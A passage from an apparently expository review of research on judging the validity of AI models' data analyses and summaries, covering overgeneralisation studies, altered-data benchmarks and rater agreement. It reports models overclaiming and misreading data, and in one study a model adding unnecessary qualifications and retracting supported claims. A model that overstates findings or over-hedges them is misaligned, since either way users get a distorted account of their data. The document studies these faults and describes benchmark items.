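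| Model | Simple request | Step by step | No inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |

Asking for accuracy made generalised conclusions more common for every model in the table except Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and multiplied the odds of one by 1.90 overall. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the instruction might work like telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, but they did not test this. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower when the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, was set to 0 rather than 0.7.

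Peters and Chin-Yee compared models with human writers using 100 medical articles that experts had already summarised for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek wrote 600 summaries of the same articles. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. If half of the experts' summaries had been generalised, for example, that ratio would mean about 83% of the models' were, not 4.85 times as many. The experts set a demanding standard because they write for other experts, and press officers might have done worse.

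Peters and Chin-Yee report that newer models tended to overgeneralise more, and that the Claude models did not differ significantly from the original abstracts. The finding about Claude is weaker than it sounds, because with the simple request, Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 40 generalised summaries of the medical abstracts and ChatGPT-4.5 produced 41, both about twice the number in the originals. The paper counts only ChatGPT-4.5 as significantly different, with a p-value of 0.047 against 0.064 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Neither meets the paper's corrected threshold of 0.025.

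### What the coding measures

Peters and Chin-Yee compared each summary with the wording of the original, and deliberately did not judge whether the evidence justified either one. A summary they counted as an overgeneralisation can therefore still follow from the study's results if the abstract was cautious, and a summary that repeats an abstract's unjustified claim is not counted as one.

The measure also depends heavily on tense. In the detailed counts for the four older models, the number of overgeneralised summaries equals the number of shifts from past to present tense for every prompt. Generics are in the present tense by definition, so the match is expected, but it means that trivial and serious changes count equally. One abstract reported that weight-loss surgery "was associated" with a lower incidence of some cancers, and DeepSeek wrote "is associated". Another concluded that a procedure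 for patients with severely reduced blood flow to the leg "was safe and could be performed successfully", and DeepSeek called it "a safe and effective treatment option". The change of tense in the first summary would mislead few readers, but "effective" in the second is a new claim about benefit.

Grawitch argues in *AI Overgeneralizes Science* that this coding can't separate exaggeration from plausible inference, because abstracts are unusually cautious and readers expect a summary to interpret the findings, as researchers do in their discussion sections. This is a fair account of the measure's limits, but someone who asks only for a summary of an abstract also needs to know which claims the researchers made and which the model added.

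How broad a claim seems also depends on who reads it. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, asked 432 people, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 how widely 18 research conclusions applied, on a five-point scale from "only to the people studied" to "all people". Biomedical researchers rated generic conclusions 0.48 points lower than laypeople did, and psychologists rated them 0.32 lower. ChatGPT-5 rated them 0.25 higher than laypeople did, and DeepSeek rated them 0.53 higher. A scientist might read "Reminders reduce missed appointments" as a finding about some clinics, while a clinic manager might assume it applies to her own. The differences are modest but could affect borderline cases, so coders need to know whose reading to use.

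### Newer models and excessive caution

The evidence on newer models is mixed. Grawitch tried the same three prompts on Peters and Chin-Yee's own article, using ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and did not reliably get the same kinds of generalisation, but acknowledges that a test on one article is only an anecdote. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) gives examples in which Gemini 3.1 and a Claude 4.5 model made scientific statements sound more certain when rewriting them. It uses the Claude model as its example of high distortion and GPT-5.4-nano as its example of low distortion, so Claude's good results in 2025 do not reliably predict how later versions will perform.

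Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, found the opposite fault. They asked 12 models to revise 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers written before ChatGPT, so that the paragraphs would hold up under peer review. In paragraphs that analysed results, the originals had 0.04 unsupported qualifications per 100 words, while the versions by OpenAI's GPT-6-astra had 1.30. Across all the paragraphs, GPT-6-astra weakened or narrowed 38% of the original claims and retracted another 7.9%.

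GPT-6-astra added almost no qualifications when the prompt asked only for polishing. When the prompt asked for a scientifically accurate paragraph, the model added about 80% as many qualifications as when the prompt asked for one that would survive review. A request for accuracy made most of the older models' summaries broader but GPT-6-astra's revisions narrower. Summarising and revising are different tasks, so this doesn't show that newer models have become more cautious in general.

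Some of the caution was justified. Two PhD students independently compared 58 claims with the full papers (kappas between 0.68 and 0.83). An automatic coder had marked 46 of these claims as retracted in GPT-6-astra's revisions and the other 12 as kept or softened. The students agreed that 28 of GPT-6-astra's changes were warranted and 10 were unnecessary. They approved all 20 changes to claims they both considered overstated or contradicted, and none of the four changes to claims they both considered supported. They also checked 60 qualifications that GPT-6-astra and two other models had added, and agreed that 36 were redundant, 16 were warranted and 3 were wrong.

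An analytical answer can also conclude less than its data support. If the figures show whether missed appointments fell at Clinic A, an answer that says they don't is wrong, even though it sounds careful. Coders should therefore record conclusions that are too narrow for the data as well as those that are too broad.

### The gap between method and claim

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, turn overclaiming about causes into a number. They use the "causal ladder" of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which has three rungs:

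| Rung | Question | Wording that signals a claim on this rung |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Association | Do A and B go together? | "correlates with", "predicts" |
| 2. Intervention | Does changing A change B? | "causally affects", "is sufficient for" |
| 3. Counterfactual | In this particular case, would B have been different if A had been? | "encodes", "computes", "the circuit" |

Coders place a study's method on the highest rung that it can support, and place the claim on the rung that its wording implies. The degree of overclaiming is

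gap = max(0, claim rung − method rung)

The clinics' records support only rung 1, so "Missed appointments were lower at Clinic A after reminders began" has a gap of 0. "Reminders reduce missed appointments" has a gap of 1. "This patient would have missed her appointment without the reminder" has a gap of 2.

Joshi and colleagues applied the method to research papers, not to models' answers. The 50 papers were on interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally. Claude Opus 4.5 extracted and coded 186 claims under human oversight, and seven language models, including Opus 4.5, then coded the same claims independently. In the first round of coding, 53.5% of the claims had a gap, and 12.4% had a gap of 2. In a typical gap of 2, researchers show that they can predict a concept from a model's internal activity, which is an association, and then write that the model "encodes" the concept.

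| What the seven models coded | Krippendorff's alpha | Claims on which all seven agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Method rung | 0.66 | 69.9% |
| Claim rung | 0.56 | 34.4% |
| Gap | 0.56 | 41.4% |

The researchers had set 0.6 as the threshold for substantial agreement on each ladder, so the method ladder passed and the claim ladder did not. The models agreed more about which methods a paper used than about how strong its claims were. The word "encodes" shows why, because the coders' instructions place it on the top rung, while a checklist for authors in the same paper places "X encodes Y" on the bottom one. Under the checklist, the typical gap of 2 would therefore be 0.

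The share of claims with a gap also depends on the coding procedure. It falls from 53.5% to 47.0% if 12 claims whose wording is merely conventional are not counted as having a gap, and it was 41.9% when Opus 4.5 repeated the coding with a fixed prompt. Joshi and colleagues treat the gap as a measure of how easily readers could misunderstand a claim, not as evidence that the findings are wrong. For the same reason, their rules ignore hedges, so "may encode" is on the same rung as "encodes". Ignoring hedges would not suit analytical answers, because the clinics' records support "reminders may have helped" but not "reminders helped".

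The ladder measures only one kind of overreach. "Reminders reduced missed appointments at Clinic A" and "Reminders reduce missed appointments everywhere" both have a gap of 1, although the second claim is much broader. *RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a single score from 0 to 1 for how far a claim's wording exceeds the evidence in its paper. Eight models scored 10,641 claims from machine-learning papers. This score can reflect every kind of overreach, but an author can't tell from a score of 0.6 what to change.

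Both projects relied on models as coders, with limited human checks. James and colleagues had two PhD-level raters score 30 claims each, and alpha between the human and model scores was 0.62. Liao and colleagues found weaker agreement with a model that judged claims from a list of each paper's methods and results. Two PhD students labelled 40 of the same claims themselves and agreed with 9 of the model's 12 "supported" labels but none of its 12 "overstated" labels.

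### Inferences that raters called hallucinations

Raters can also define the data too narrowly. In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients*, Wrenn, Behrens and colleagues (2026) studied 31 phone calls in which doctors arranged to transfer patients with suspected heart attacks. Software transcribed each call and GPT-4o summarised it. Two of seven resident physicians then listened to the recording and scored the summary from 1 to 5 on eight criteria. One criterion was whether the summary was free from hallucination, which the researchers defined as information that raters could not verify in the audio.

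The average score for this item was 4.4, tied with thoroughness for the lowest of the eight. The raters' comments show that they marked summaries down for inferences that were often clinically accurate. In one call, the doctor mentioned that the patient had an altered mental state and a history of cirrhosis, or scarring of the liver, and GPT-4o inferred hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disorder caused by liver disease. In several other calls, it inferred from the patient's vital signs or appearance whether their circulation was stable. The prompt had asked for "any vitals or information about hemodynamic stability", so raters penalised the model for providing something the researchers had requested.

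The same item also covered real errors. Several times, GPT-4o reported that a patient had received a drug when the doctor had said only that it was ready or under consideration. That misreading is dangerous, but the score doesn't distinguish it from a reasonable inference about circulation. Wrenn and colleagues recommend scoring fabrication and valid inference separately. They had dropped an item called "synthesized" from the original rating form because they considered it irrelevant to the calls. That item might have let raters credit a useful combination of facts.

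The two raters gave the same score 62% of the time, and their mean weighted kappa was 0.19. The kappa covers all eight items, and it tends to be lower when most scores are high, as they were here. It therefore doesn't show how much the raters disagreed about inference. However, in the five summaries they disagreed on most, freedom from hallucination was one of the three items with the largest differences.

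### Telling a sound inference from an illogical one

Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad (2024), in *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization*, use the term "circumstantial inference" for a statement that a conversation makes plausible but does not directly support. They argue that whether such an inference is acceptable depends on context. Guessing that two speakers are related usually matters less than inferring diabetes from a doctor's discussion of a patient's blood sugar.

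Two examples from Ferracane and colleagues show that some plausible inferences have much better support than others. In one conversation, Greg calls Betsy "honey" and they argue about who will collect Johnny from kindergarten, which is normally Greg's job on Tuesdays. GPT-4 called Johnny "their son". In the other, Peyton has been asking Cameron to bring a video game, and Cameron replies, "Honey, I am not having enough time to come home." The summary called Peyton a daughter. Ferracane and colleagues put both inferences in the same category, but the second has less support because Peyton could just as easily be Cameron's partner.

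A rater can test an inference by asking what else could have produced the same data. The evening hours could also explain the fall at Clinic A, so "Reminders may have helped" is a sound conclusion but "So reminders worked" is not. Johnny could be a nephew, but the shared routine makes "son" much more likely, and a wrong guess would matter little. The inference about hepatic encephalopathy is harder to judge. An infection or a drug can also confuse a patient with cirrhosis, so "possible hepatic encephalopathy" would be sound, but a firm diagnosis would need more support from the call.

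An inference is also safer if the answer includes the evidence for it. Wrenn and colleagues point out that a doctor who receives the vital signs can interpret them differently from the model. If the answer says only that the patient has received a drug, the doctor has no such evidence to check.

### How the rule on inference changes scores

If raters accept only what the source states, they can check each statement against it without deciding whether an inference is reasonable. This is the right rule for a list of drugs a patient has received. But the manager can already read her table, and she asks a model what it shows because she wants an interpretation. Under a rule that forbids inference, an answer that merely repeats her figures would score best.

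If raters instead expect a model to draw inferences, as they would a human analyst, they can give credit for a useful interpretation. But they then need enough knowledge to recognise rival explanations, and they may accept a persuasive guess.

The choice can reverse a comparison between models. Suppose two models each make ten statements about the same data:

| | Restates the data | Sound inference | Unsound inference | Score if only stated content counts | Score if sound inferences also count |
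|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 9 | 0 | 1 | 90% | 90% |
| Model Y | 6 | 4 | 0 | 60% | 100% |

The effect can be large in practice. Ferracane and colleagues found that circumstantial inferences made up about 38% of the errors in summaries by GPT-4 and Alpaca-13B, but only 1% of the errors by BART, an older summarisation model. Accepting all of these inferences would remove them from the error count, including weak guesses like the one about Peyton. Raters, whether people or models, should therefore count restatements, sound inferences and unsound inferences separately, so that readers can calculate the score under either rule.

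## Experiments in which the right answer is known

Raters who compare an answer with its data have to decide which inferences are sound, and they often disagree. Experimenters can avoid much of this disagreement by changing the data in a known way and checking whether the model's conclusion changes as it should. They can also ask questions whose answers someone has already worked out and checked.

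The two clinics' records can illustrate the first method. In the original table, missed appointments at Clinic B rose from 80 to 82 per 1,000 after reminders began.

| Change to the table | What a valid answer should do |
|---|---|
| Clinic B's later figure becomes 60 | Report that missed appointments fell at both clinics |
| Clinic B's later figure disappears | Explain that the table doesn't show what happened at Clinic B |
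| A second row for Clinic B gives 60 instead of 82 | Point out the contradiction |
| The two clinics swap places in the table | Stay the same |

If Clinic B's later figure is removed from the table and the model's output still includes the claim that the clinic hardly changed, anyone can see without an expert's opinion that the claim can't have come from the table.

### Questions that the data can't answer

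For *TrustDABench*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) took questions about spreadsheets and other data files from two existing collections and made 2,340 altered versions, using 19 kinds of change. Seven kinds remove necessary evidence or make it contradictory, so the model should decline to answer or ask for clarification. The other twelve rearrange the data or add irrelevant material, which should not change the answer. Language models made the alterations, and ten experts checked them. The researchers kept an alteration only if at least 90% of the experts' votes were that it was valid.

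One of the files contains performance ratings for outsourced staff. The task is to find the mean performance score and the proportions of high and low performers. The original file has a column called "Total Score" and another called "Dimension Score 1", each with 619 values. The alteration renames the second column "Total Score" and changes nothing else. One column gives a mean of 3.93 and 58.48% high performers, while the other gives 3.96 and 69.79%. Since nothing in the altered file shows which column is the real total, the correct response is to ask which one to use.

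OpenAI's GPT-5.5 noticed the two identically named columns and found that they differed in 399 rows. The software that opened the file had automatically added ".1" to one of the names, and the model chose the column without the suffix, answering 3.93, 58.48% and 1.78%. One of the two columns is the real total, so this answer may be true, but it isn't valid. The model made an illogical extrapolation by choosing a column for a reason unrelated to staff performance, and an omission by not mentioning the other column.

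Shi and colleagues gave 1 point for a full refusal with the right reason, half a point for an answer that recognised the problem but still offered a result, and 0 otherwise. They tested eight models that were available by August 2026. The table gives each model's average across the two collections:

| Model | Score on unanswerable questions | Correct answers lost after harmless changes |
|---|---|---|
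| GPT-5.5 | 24.2% | 13.2% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 14.9% | 11.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13.6% | 9.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12.2% | 13.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.1% | 10.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.5% | 37.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 6.0% | 16.8% |

Even GPT-5.5 failed to give a valid refusal to about two-thirds of the unanswerable questions. The eight models scored an average of 16.49% when evidence was missing but only 0.46% when it was contradictory. Missing data can force a model to look for a substitute, but its code usually runs without trouble on contradictory data. Shi and colleagues examined the failures in one collection and found that about three-quarters were answers that gave no hint of a problem.

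Some of the contradictions are hard to recognise, which may help explain the very low score. One file lists launches of kitchen range hoods, including 43 units of one model. The alteration adds a second row with the same model and barcode range but 25 units. Claude Sonnet 5 added up every row and reported 1,176 units, although the total should be 1,151 or 1,133, depending on which row is right. A careful analyst might also have taken the two rows for separate launches. Shi and colleagues told the models that made the alterations not to treat ordinary repeat records as conflicts. The experts approved the results, but they saw the original file and a record of the change before voting, so their approval doesn't show that they would have spotted the contradiction unaided.

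The scoring is also strict, because a full refusal can't include a concrete result. If GPT-5.5 had reported both means and explained the conflict between the columns, it would probably have received only half a point, though many managers would find that answer more useful than a request for clarification. A language model decided which answers counted as refusals, so the method reduces the need for judgement but doesn't remove it.

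Missing columns account for the largest share of the 3,695 failures in Shi and colleagues' breakdown, 27.1%, even though models handled them better than most other changes. The collection contains more questions with a missing column than any other kind, which makes their share large.

The harmless change that did the most damage for every model was adding rows that the file clearly marks as something other than observations, such as totals or test entries. In the clinics' table, for example, a model might count an added row labelled "Average of both clinics" as a third clinic. Reordering rows or columns did much less damage. Some of this damage may reflect ordinary variation in the models' output, because the measure counts right answers that become wrong but not wrong answers that become right.

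### Finding an error and handling it

The tables in *Radar* (2025) contain planted errors that a careful reader could notice, such as an implausibly high number of calories burned on a short walk. OpenAI's o4-mini, a 2025 model, answered every question about the clean tables correctly when it could run code, but its performance dropped by 59% on the tables with errors.

A wrong answer to such a question doesn't show whether the model missed the error or noticed it and handled it badly. Suppose the clinics' table gave Clinic A's later figure as 900 missed appointments per 1,000. An analyst who noticed that this is implausible would still have to decide how to handle it. The analyst can correct the entry if weekly figures elsewhere in the table average 90, but should otherwise leave it out.

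Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables*, separated these two steps. Reviewers went through 154 of the altered *Radar* questions, found the errors that could affect each answer, and decided whether to correct the value or drop the row. The researchers then gave models the same questions with three versions of each table: the original, one with a marker around every relevant error, and one that the reviewers had already repaired. The models received instructions to correct a marked value where the table supported a correction and otherwise to exclude its row. This table shows the share of correct answers when the models could run code:

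| Model | Original table | Errors marked | Errors repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Plus | 46.8% | 56.5% | 98.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 25.3% | 33.8% | 92.9% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 47.4% | 58.4% | 97.4% |

Marking the errors raised accuracy by 8 to 11 percentage points, but the confidence intervals for these gains all included or touched zero. Repairing the errors added another 39 to 59 points. The models could therefore do the calculations, and knowing where the errors were did not remove most of their difficulty. The marker may explain part of the gap, because it put extra text into cells that the code had to clean. When the models couldn't run code, Qwen Plus and GPT-5 Mini got only 29.2% and 37.0% right even with repaired tables, probably because the arithmetic was too hard.

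A second experiment in the same paper supports this conclusion without using markers. Qwen Plus inspected each table five times with the rows in different orders. It was then given the combined list of suspected errors, with detailed advice on handling them, and answered the question. It found every relevant error in 111 of 141 tables but answered the questions about 39 of those tables wrongly. It answered 16 of the other 30 questions correctly despite missing at least one relevant error in each table.

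Whether a model found the errors depended partly on where they were. Zhang and colleagues moved the faulty rows from near the top of a table to near the bottom, which changed neither the data nor the right answer. Without code, GPT-5 Mini found all the relevant errors 43.9% of the time when they were near the top and 60.6% of the time near the bottom. The other two models improved by about 12 percentage points each. All three did worse when the faulty rows were spread out.

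These discovery rates don't include false alarms, which were common. In the experiment with five inspections, Qwen Plus flagged at least one row in 10 of the 13 tables that had no relevant errors. The three models in the table were not among the strongest when Zhang and colleagues ran them in August and September 2026, so the rates may not apply to the best models.

### Plots that contradict expectations

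A model may describe data correctly by using the data or by relying on what such data usually show. If the clinics' records had shown a fall at both clinics, a model could have reported this without using the records, since reminders usually work. Experimenters need data that contradict the usual pattern to tell which the model did.

Couch and Altman (2025), in *When plotting, LLMs see what they expect to see*, describe such a test, called bluffbench. They secretly altered 11 well-known practice datasets, then asked models to plot them and say what the plots showed. One dataset lists the horsepower and fuel efficiency of several cars. More powerful cars normally travel fewer miles per gallon, so the usual plot slopes downwards. Couch and Altman subtracted each car's horsepower from the highest horsepower in the dataset, which made the plot slope upwards.

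GPT-5 described a "Clear negative association" in this upward-sloping plot, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made the same mistake. The cause of these misreadings is unusually clear, because the models described the relationship found in the original data.

Few people secretly alter famous datasets, so Couch and Altman also created 13 datasets whose names suggest a relationship that the data don't show. One gives weekly study hours and exam scores for 75 students. Hours and scores are essentially uncorrelated, except that students who study 20 to 25 hours do very well. All three models mentioned this group in the answers that Couch and Altman quote. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 added that more study was associated with slightly better scores on average, which could count as a partial misreading.

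The models did better on these datasets, but Couch and Altman still estimate that a model had only about a 50% chance of noticing something odd. Telling the models to look at the plot and set aside their prior knowledge made little difference. The test covers 24 datasets, with three runs per model on each, and the models date from 2025, so it isn't good evidence of how often current models make this mistake.

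### Why an answer was wrong

Experimenters can also leave the data unaltered and ask questions whose answers people have checked. *Data Analysis in the Wild* (Hasegawa, Sampat and colleagues, 2026) uses data from government websites, in tables that average about 210,000 rows. Language models drafted the questions and the code for answering them, and two groups of people checked both. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest accuracy on individual questions, 53.4%, using a system that let it test and revise its code. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, reached 50.2% with the same system.

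The researchers then sorted Gemini 2.5 Flash's errors by cause:

| Cause | Share of errors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or missing filter | 32.4% | Adding the rows for men, women and the total, which counts everyone twice |
| Failed conversion of data | 23.2% | Treating "1,234,567" as text instead of a number |
| Error carried over from an earlier question | 8.7% | Applying a sound method to a wrong earlier result |
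| Faulty plot | 6.8% | Showing the wrong period |
| Wrong table | 4.3% | Using the table for a different year |
| Misunderstood reference material | 3.9% | Misapplying a guide to the data's codes |
| Other causes | 20.7% | |

Most of these causes lead to a misreading, in which the answer states a figure that the data contradict. The distribution covers only one model, and another model's could be very different.

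A study that labels answers only as correct or incorrect loses this information. Nogueira, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *How Effectively Do LLMs Automate Data Analysis?*, asked three systems 108 questions about student records, Brazilian farm loans and HIV statistics. ChatGPT's Data Analyst answered 72.2% correctly, Grok 3 answered 45.4% and Qwen2.5-Max answered 8.3%. The researchers submitted the paper in April 2025, so these scores are now history, but their descriptions of the failures show how much the label "incorrect" can cover:

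| What went wrong | Fault in the answer |
|---|---|
| Qwen's code crashed before it produced a result | None, because there was no answer |
| ChatGPT used the wrong column to study change over time | Misreading |
| Grok removed loan records with a company number of 0, which were valid | Omission |
| ChatGPT's predictions relied on data that gave away the outcome | Illogical extrapolation |

Crashes account for much of Qwen's low score. It produced output for only about one in six questions on the HIV data. A crash doesn't mislead anyone, but a user could easily believe a loan total that omits valid records. The gap between Grok's and Qwen's scores therefore doesn't measure how much more often Qwen drew bad conclusions from data it processed.

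Some of the 108 questions also had no single right answer. For one, the system had to suggest which programmes municipalities with low investment could switch to in order to increase the value of their loan contracts, proposing three options and choosing the best. Grading such an answer requires the kind of judgement that questions with known answers are supposed to make unnecessary.

### Questions with several defensible analyses

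Even a factual question can have several reasonable answers. If a manager asks whether missed appointments fell, one analyst might count same-day cancellations as missed and another might exclude them. Their different figures could both be valid, as long as each analyst explained the choice.

In their second task, Hasegawa and colleagues gave models six datasets without a question, asked for the main findings, and compared these with the findings in official reports on the same data. In a sample of 280 comparisons, no finding scored 3 or more out of 5 for matching the report's figures. The researchers conclude that the models can't calculate and present specific values accurately. They may be right, but a model that correctly reported different figures would also score poorly, because the score measures only agreement with the report.

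For *BLADE*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2024) collected many acceptable analyses by giving 12 research questions and datasets to 11 experts, who worked independently and then reviewed each other's decisions. One question was whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. An expert might decide to account for a player's physical presence, and to measure it by body mass index, calculated from height and weight. A model receives credit for each decision that matches one the experts accepted, even if its overall analysis is unlike any of theirs.

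The experts' agreement rate was 75% for decisions about preparing the data and 80% for the choice of variables. Gu and colleagues also had GPT-4 propose further decisions, for which the rates were only 27% and 13%. The researchers excluded many of the disputed decisions from the final list. This helps keep bad decisions off the list, but a sound decision that the experts didn't consider, or couldn't agree on, receives no more credit than a bad one.

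By Gu and colleagues' own account, *BLADE* also doesn't test how a model interprets its results, which is the step most relevant to validity. A model could choose an excellent method for the clinics' data, find no clear effect, and still write that reminders work everywhere. The models they tested date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current models.

The same model can also analyze the same data differently from run to run. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) gave six models records of government appointments in a Canadian province and asked them to combine the files, work out how often departments reappointed people, and fit a regression. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini Pro 3, which were recent in February 2026. Each model did the task ten times for every combination of two ways of giving the instructions and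 four temperature settings, for 480 runs in total.

Most completed runs found no statistically significant relationship, as did a human analyst. But the estimated slope varied in size and sign, and a few runs gave results that a reader could take as evidence of a significant relationship. Results could differ between runs even at temperature 0. They differed mainly because models made different choices when preparing the data, including which files to include, how to order tied records, and whether to keep records with no organisation named.

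Human analysts vary in the same way. Cui and Alexander note that 20 of the 29 teams that analysed the football data found a statistically significant effect of skin tone. They therefore don't treat a model's result as wrong just because it differs from their human analyst's.

An experimenter can remove this ambiguity by specifying every choice in the question, such as how to handle ties and missing values. The answer is then easy to check, but the question no longer tests whether the model can make sensible choices itself. A model's conclusion can also vary between runs on the same data, so a change after the data is altered might not be due to the alteration. Researchers should therefore run both versions several times and compare the results.

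### Would experts notice the same faults?

The designs differ in which fault they isolate:

| Experiment | Fault it mainly isolates |
|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, unanswerable questions | Illogical extrapolation, and omission where the model ignores contradictory data |
| Shi and colleagues, harmless changes | Misreading caused by the form of the data |
| Zhang and colleagues | Omission if the model overlooks signs of an error, illogical extrapolation if it makes an unsupported repair |
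| Couch and Altman | Outright misreading caused by expectations |
| Hasegawa and colleagues, checked questions | Mostly misreading, sorted by cause |
| Nogueira and colleagues | None, because one label covers every failure |
| Gu and colleagues | None, because the test covers the choice of method |
| Cui and Alexander | None, because a different result may still be valid |

None of these experiments is well suited to detecting the most ordinary kind of omission, such as leaving out Clinic B when the manager asks a general question about reminders. Most of the checked questions are about particular results, so the model has little choice about what to include. When a question is open-ended, someone has to decide what a complete answer should contain, as in expert grading.

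An experiment can reliably expose a fault without showing that experts would notice it in an ordinary answer. GPT-5.5's answer about staff ratings contains three plausible figures, correctly calculated from a column with the right name. The experimenters knew the answer was unsupported because they had renamed the other column. An expert who saw only the answer would have no reason to object, and one who also had the file would need to notice the duplicate name and work out that it mattered. Experts may find other faults easier to notice, such as an answer that describes an upward slope as downward when they have the plot in front of them.

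Researchers could measure how well experts catch planted faults by giving them the altered files and the models' answers, without revealing what had changed. They would also have to include unaltered files, because an expert who objects to every answer would catch all the faults.

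## How closely expert raters agree

Few studies plant faults to check whether experts catch them, so readers usually have to judge expert scores by how closely the experts agree. Agreement varies widely between studies, partly because they use different statistics. A weighted kappa, an alpha and an ICC for the mean of 12 raters measure different things, so an ICC of 0.60 in one study doesn't show closer agreement than a kappa of 0.50 in another. Comparisons within a study are safer because the raters and the statistic stay the same.

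### Conclusions and the reasoning behind them

Fu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models serve as consultants for forensic cause of death*, took the records of 118 deaths from a Chinese government case library, removed the official analysis and conclusion, and asked language models to supply both. Two senior forensic pathologists scored each answer from 1 to 5 for the accuracy of its conclusion and again for the quality of its inference, using the official versions as a reference. To prepare, they scored five cases separately and then agreed on the criteria. The table shows weighted kappa with linear weights, and 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

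| Model | Cases | Accuracy of conclusion | Quality of inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 118 | 0.72 (0.62–0.81) | 0.52 (0.39–0.65) |
| OpenAI o3 | 118 | 0.74 (0.65–0.83) | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 118 | 0.67 (0.57–0.79) | 0.50 (0.36–0.63) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 118 | 0.82 (0.74–0.90) | 0.50 (0.44–0.67) |
| DeepSeek-R1:32b | 30 | 0.71 (0.53–0.90) | 0.72 (0.51–0.94) |

For all four models tested on every case, the pathologists agreed more about the conclusions than about the inferences. The gap is widest for DeepSeek-R1, although its 0.50 is oddly low within its interval and may be a misprint. DeepSeek-R1:32b, a smaller model, is the exception, but its 0.72 for inference comes from only 30 cases, so it is weak evidence that the pathologists found this model's reasoning easier to judge.

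An official conclusion names a cause of death, so a rater can quickly see whether the model named the same one. Judging the inference takes more discretion. In one case, the record included tests that found no alcohol or common poisons, but Gemini's analysis did not use them to rule out poisoning. The omission reduced its score to 4, although another expert might consider it trivial or more serious.

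The pathologists agreed less on the score for the quality of the inference. That score matters more for validity, because a model can name the official cause of death for a bad reason. Fu and colleagues found that GPT-4o and o3 occasionally reached correct conclusions through rather short chains of reasoning.

### Labels for a failure

Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, found a much larger gap between agreement on whether an answer is correct and agreement on what went wrong with it. He gave 12 models school-level maths problems in 11 languages and looked for a failure he calls "Compositional Collapse", in which a model notices a necessary part of the problem and then drops or misuses it. Claude Sonnet 5, the "inspector", marked whether each answer was correct and whether it showed the failure. Native speakers and two other models judged a sample of 179 answers.

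Everyone almost always agreed with the inspector about which answers were wrong, with kappas from 0.854 to 0.932. For the failure itself, the kappas were only 0.049 to 0.348. It would be easy to conclude that raters can't agree on why an answer fails, but these kappas all measure agreement with one model. When Beesetty had a different native speaker of each language judge the wrong answers again, the people agreed with each other fairly well:

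| Who judged whether the answer showed the failure | Answers | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector and first native speaker | 142 | 0.093 |
| Inspector and DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 142 | 0.348 |
| Inspector and Qwen2.5-32b | 142 | 0.049 |
| Two native speakers | 121 | 0.659 |
| Inspector with the people's instructions, and second native speaker | 106 | 0.636 |

The bottom row suggests that the instructions caused most of the disagreement. The native speakers had a short definition, one example and a yes/no question. The original inspector had a broader definition, no example, and an instruction to look for evidence of several failures. It found this failure in 66.2% of the 142 answers, while the first group of native speakers found it in 36.6%. When the same model received the native speakers' instructions, its kappa with the second group rose from 0.147 to 0.636 on the same 106 answers.

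The 0.659 is probably somewhat too high. It excludes 21 answers that the second native speakers marked as unclear, and would fall to 0.467 if all 21 counted as showing the failure. Both groups also saw the same example, which may have led them to the same narrow reading of the definition. The raters were also native speakers judging school maths, not specialists judging an analysis of data.

Some of the disagreement came from faulty problems. In the English version of one, a man's dogs each have 13 puppies "with spots", but the Bengali and Chinese translations leave out the spots. The translated text supports an answer of 11%, but the reference answer is 89%, so a model that gave the valid answer was marked wrong. Among 32 Bengali and Chinese answers to this problem and a similar one, the inspector found the failure in 27, one group of native speakers found it in 4, and the other group found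 it in 8.

Agreement about one failure also doesn't show how common it is compared with others. Half of the wrong answers had evidence of more than one failure, usually this one together with an argument that started without mistakes but later went wrong. When Beesetty allowed only one label per answer, Compositional Collapse accounted for 26.4% to 76.4% of failures, depending only on which label his program checked first.

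### Twelve experts and 23 findings

*Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that reads records of AI agents at work and reports patterns in their failures, so its findings are analytical answers. The paper compares one report from this system with one from a simpler system, both based on the same 250 records of an agent working on spreadsheets. Twelve software engineers who develop AI agents scored all 23 findings for correctness, depth, quality of evidence and usefulness as a basis for action, each on a scale of 1 to 5. They could check the findings against the records but didn't know which system had produced each finding.

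Krippendorff's alpha was 0.10, which means that individual engineers agreed very little. The ICC for the mean of all 12 was 0.60. These numbers are consistent, as reversing the Spearman–Brown formula to get the ICC for one engineer shows:

0.60 / (12 − 11 × 0.60) = 0.60 / 5.4 ≈ 0.11

The same formula shows how many engineers the researchers would have needed for an ICC of 0.80:

32 × 0.111 / (1 + 31 × 0.111) ≈ 0.80

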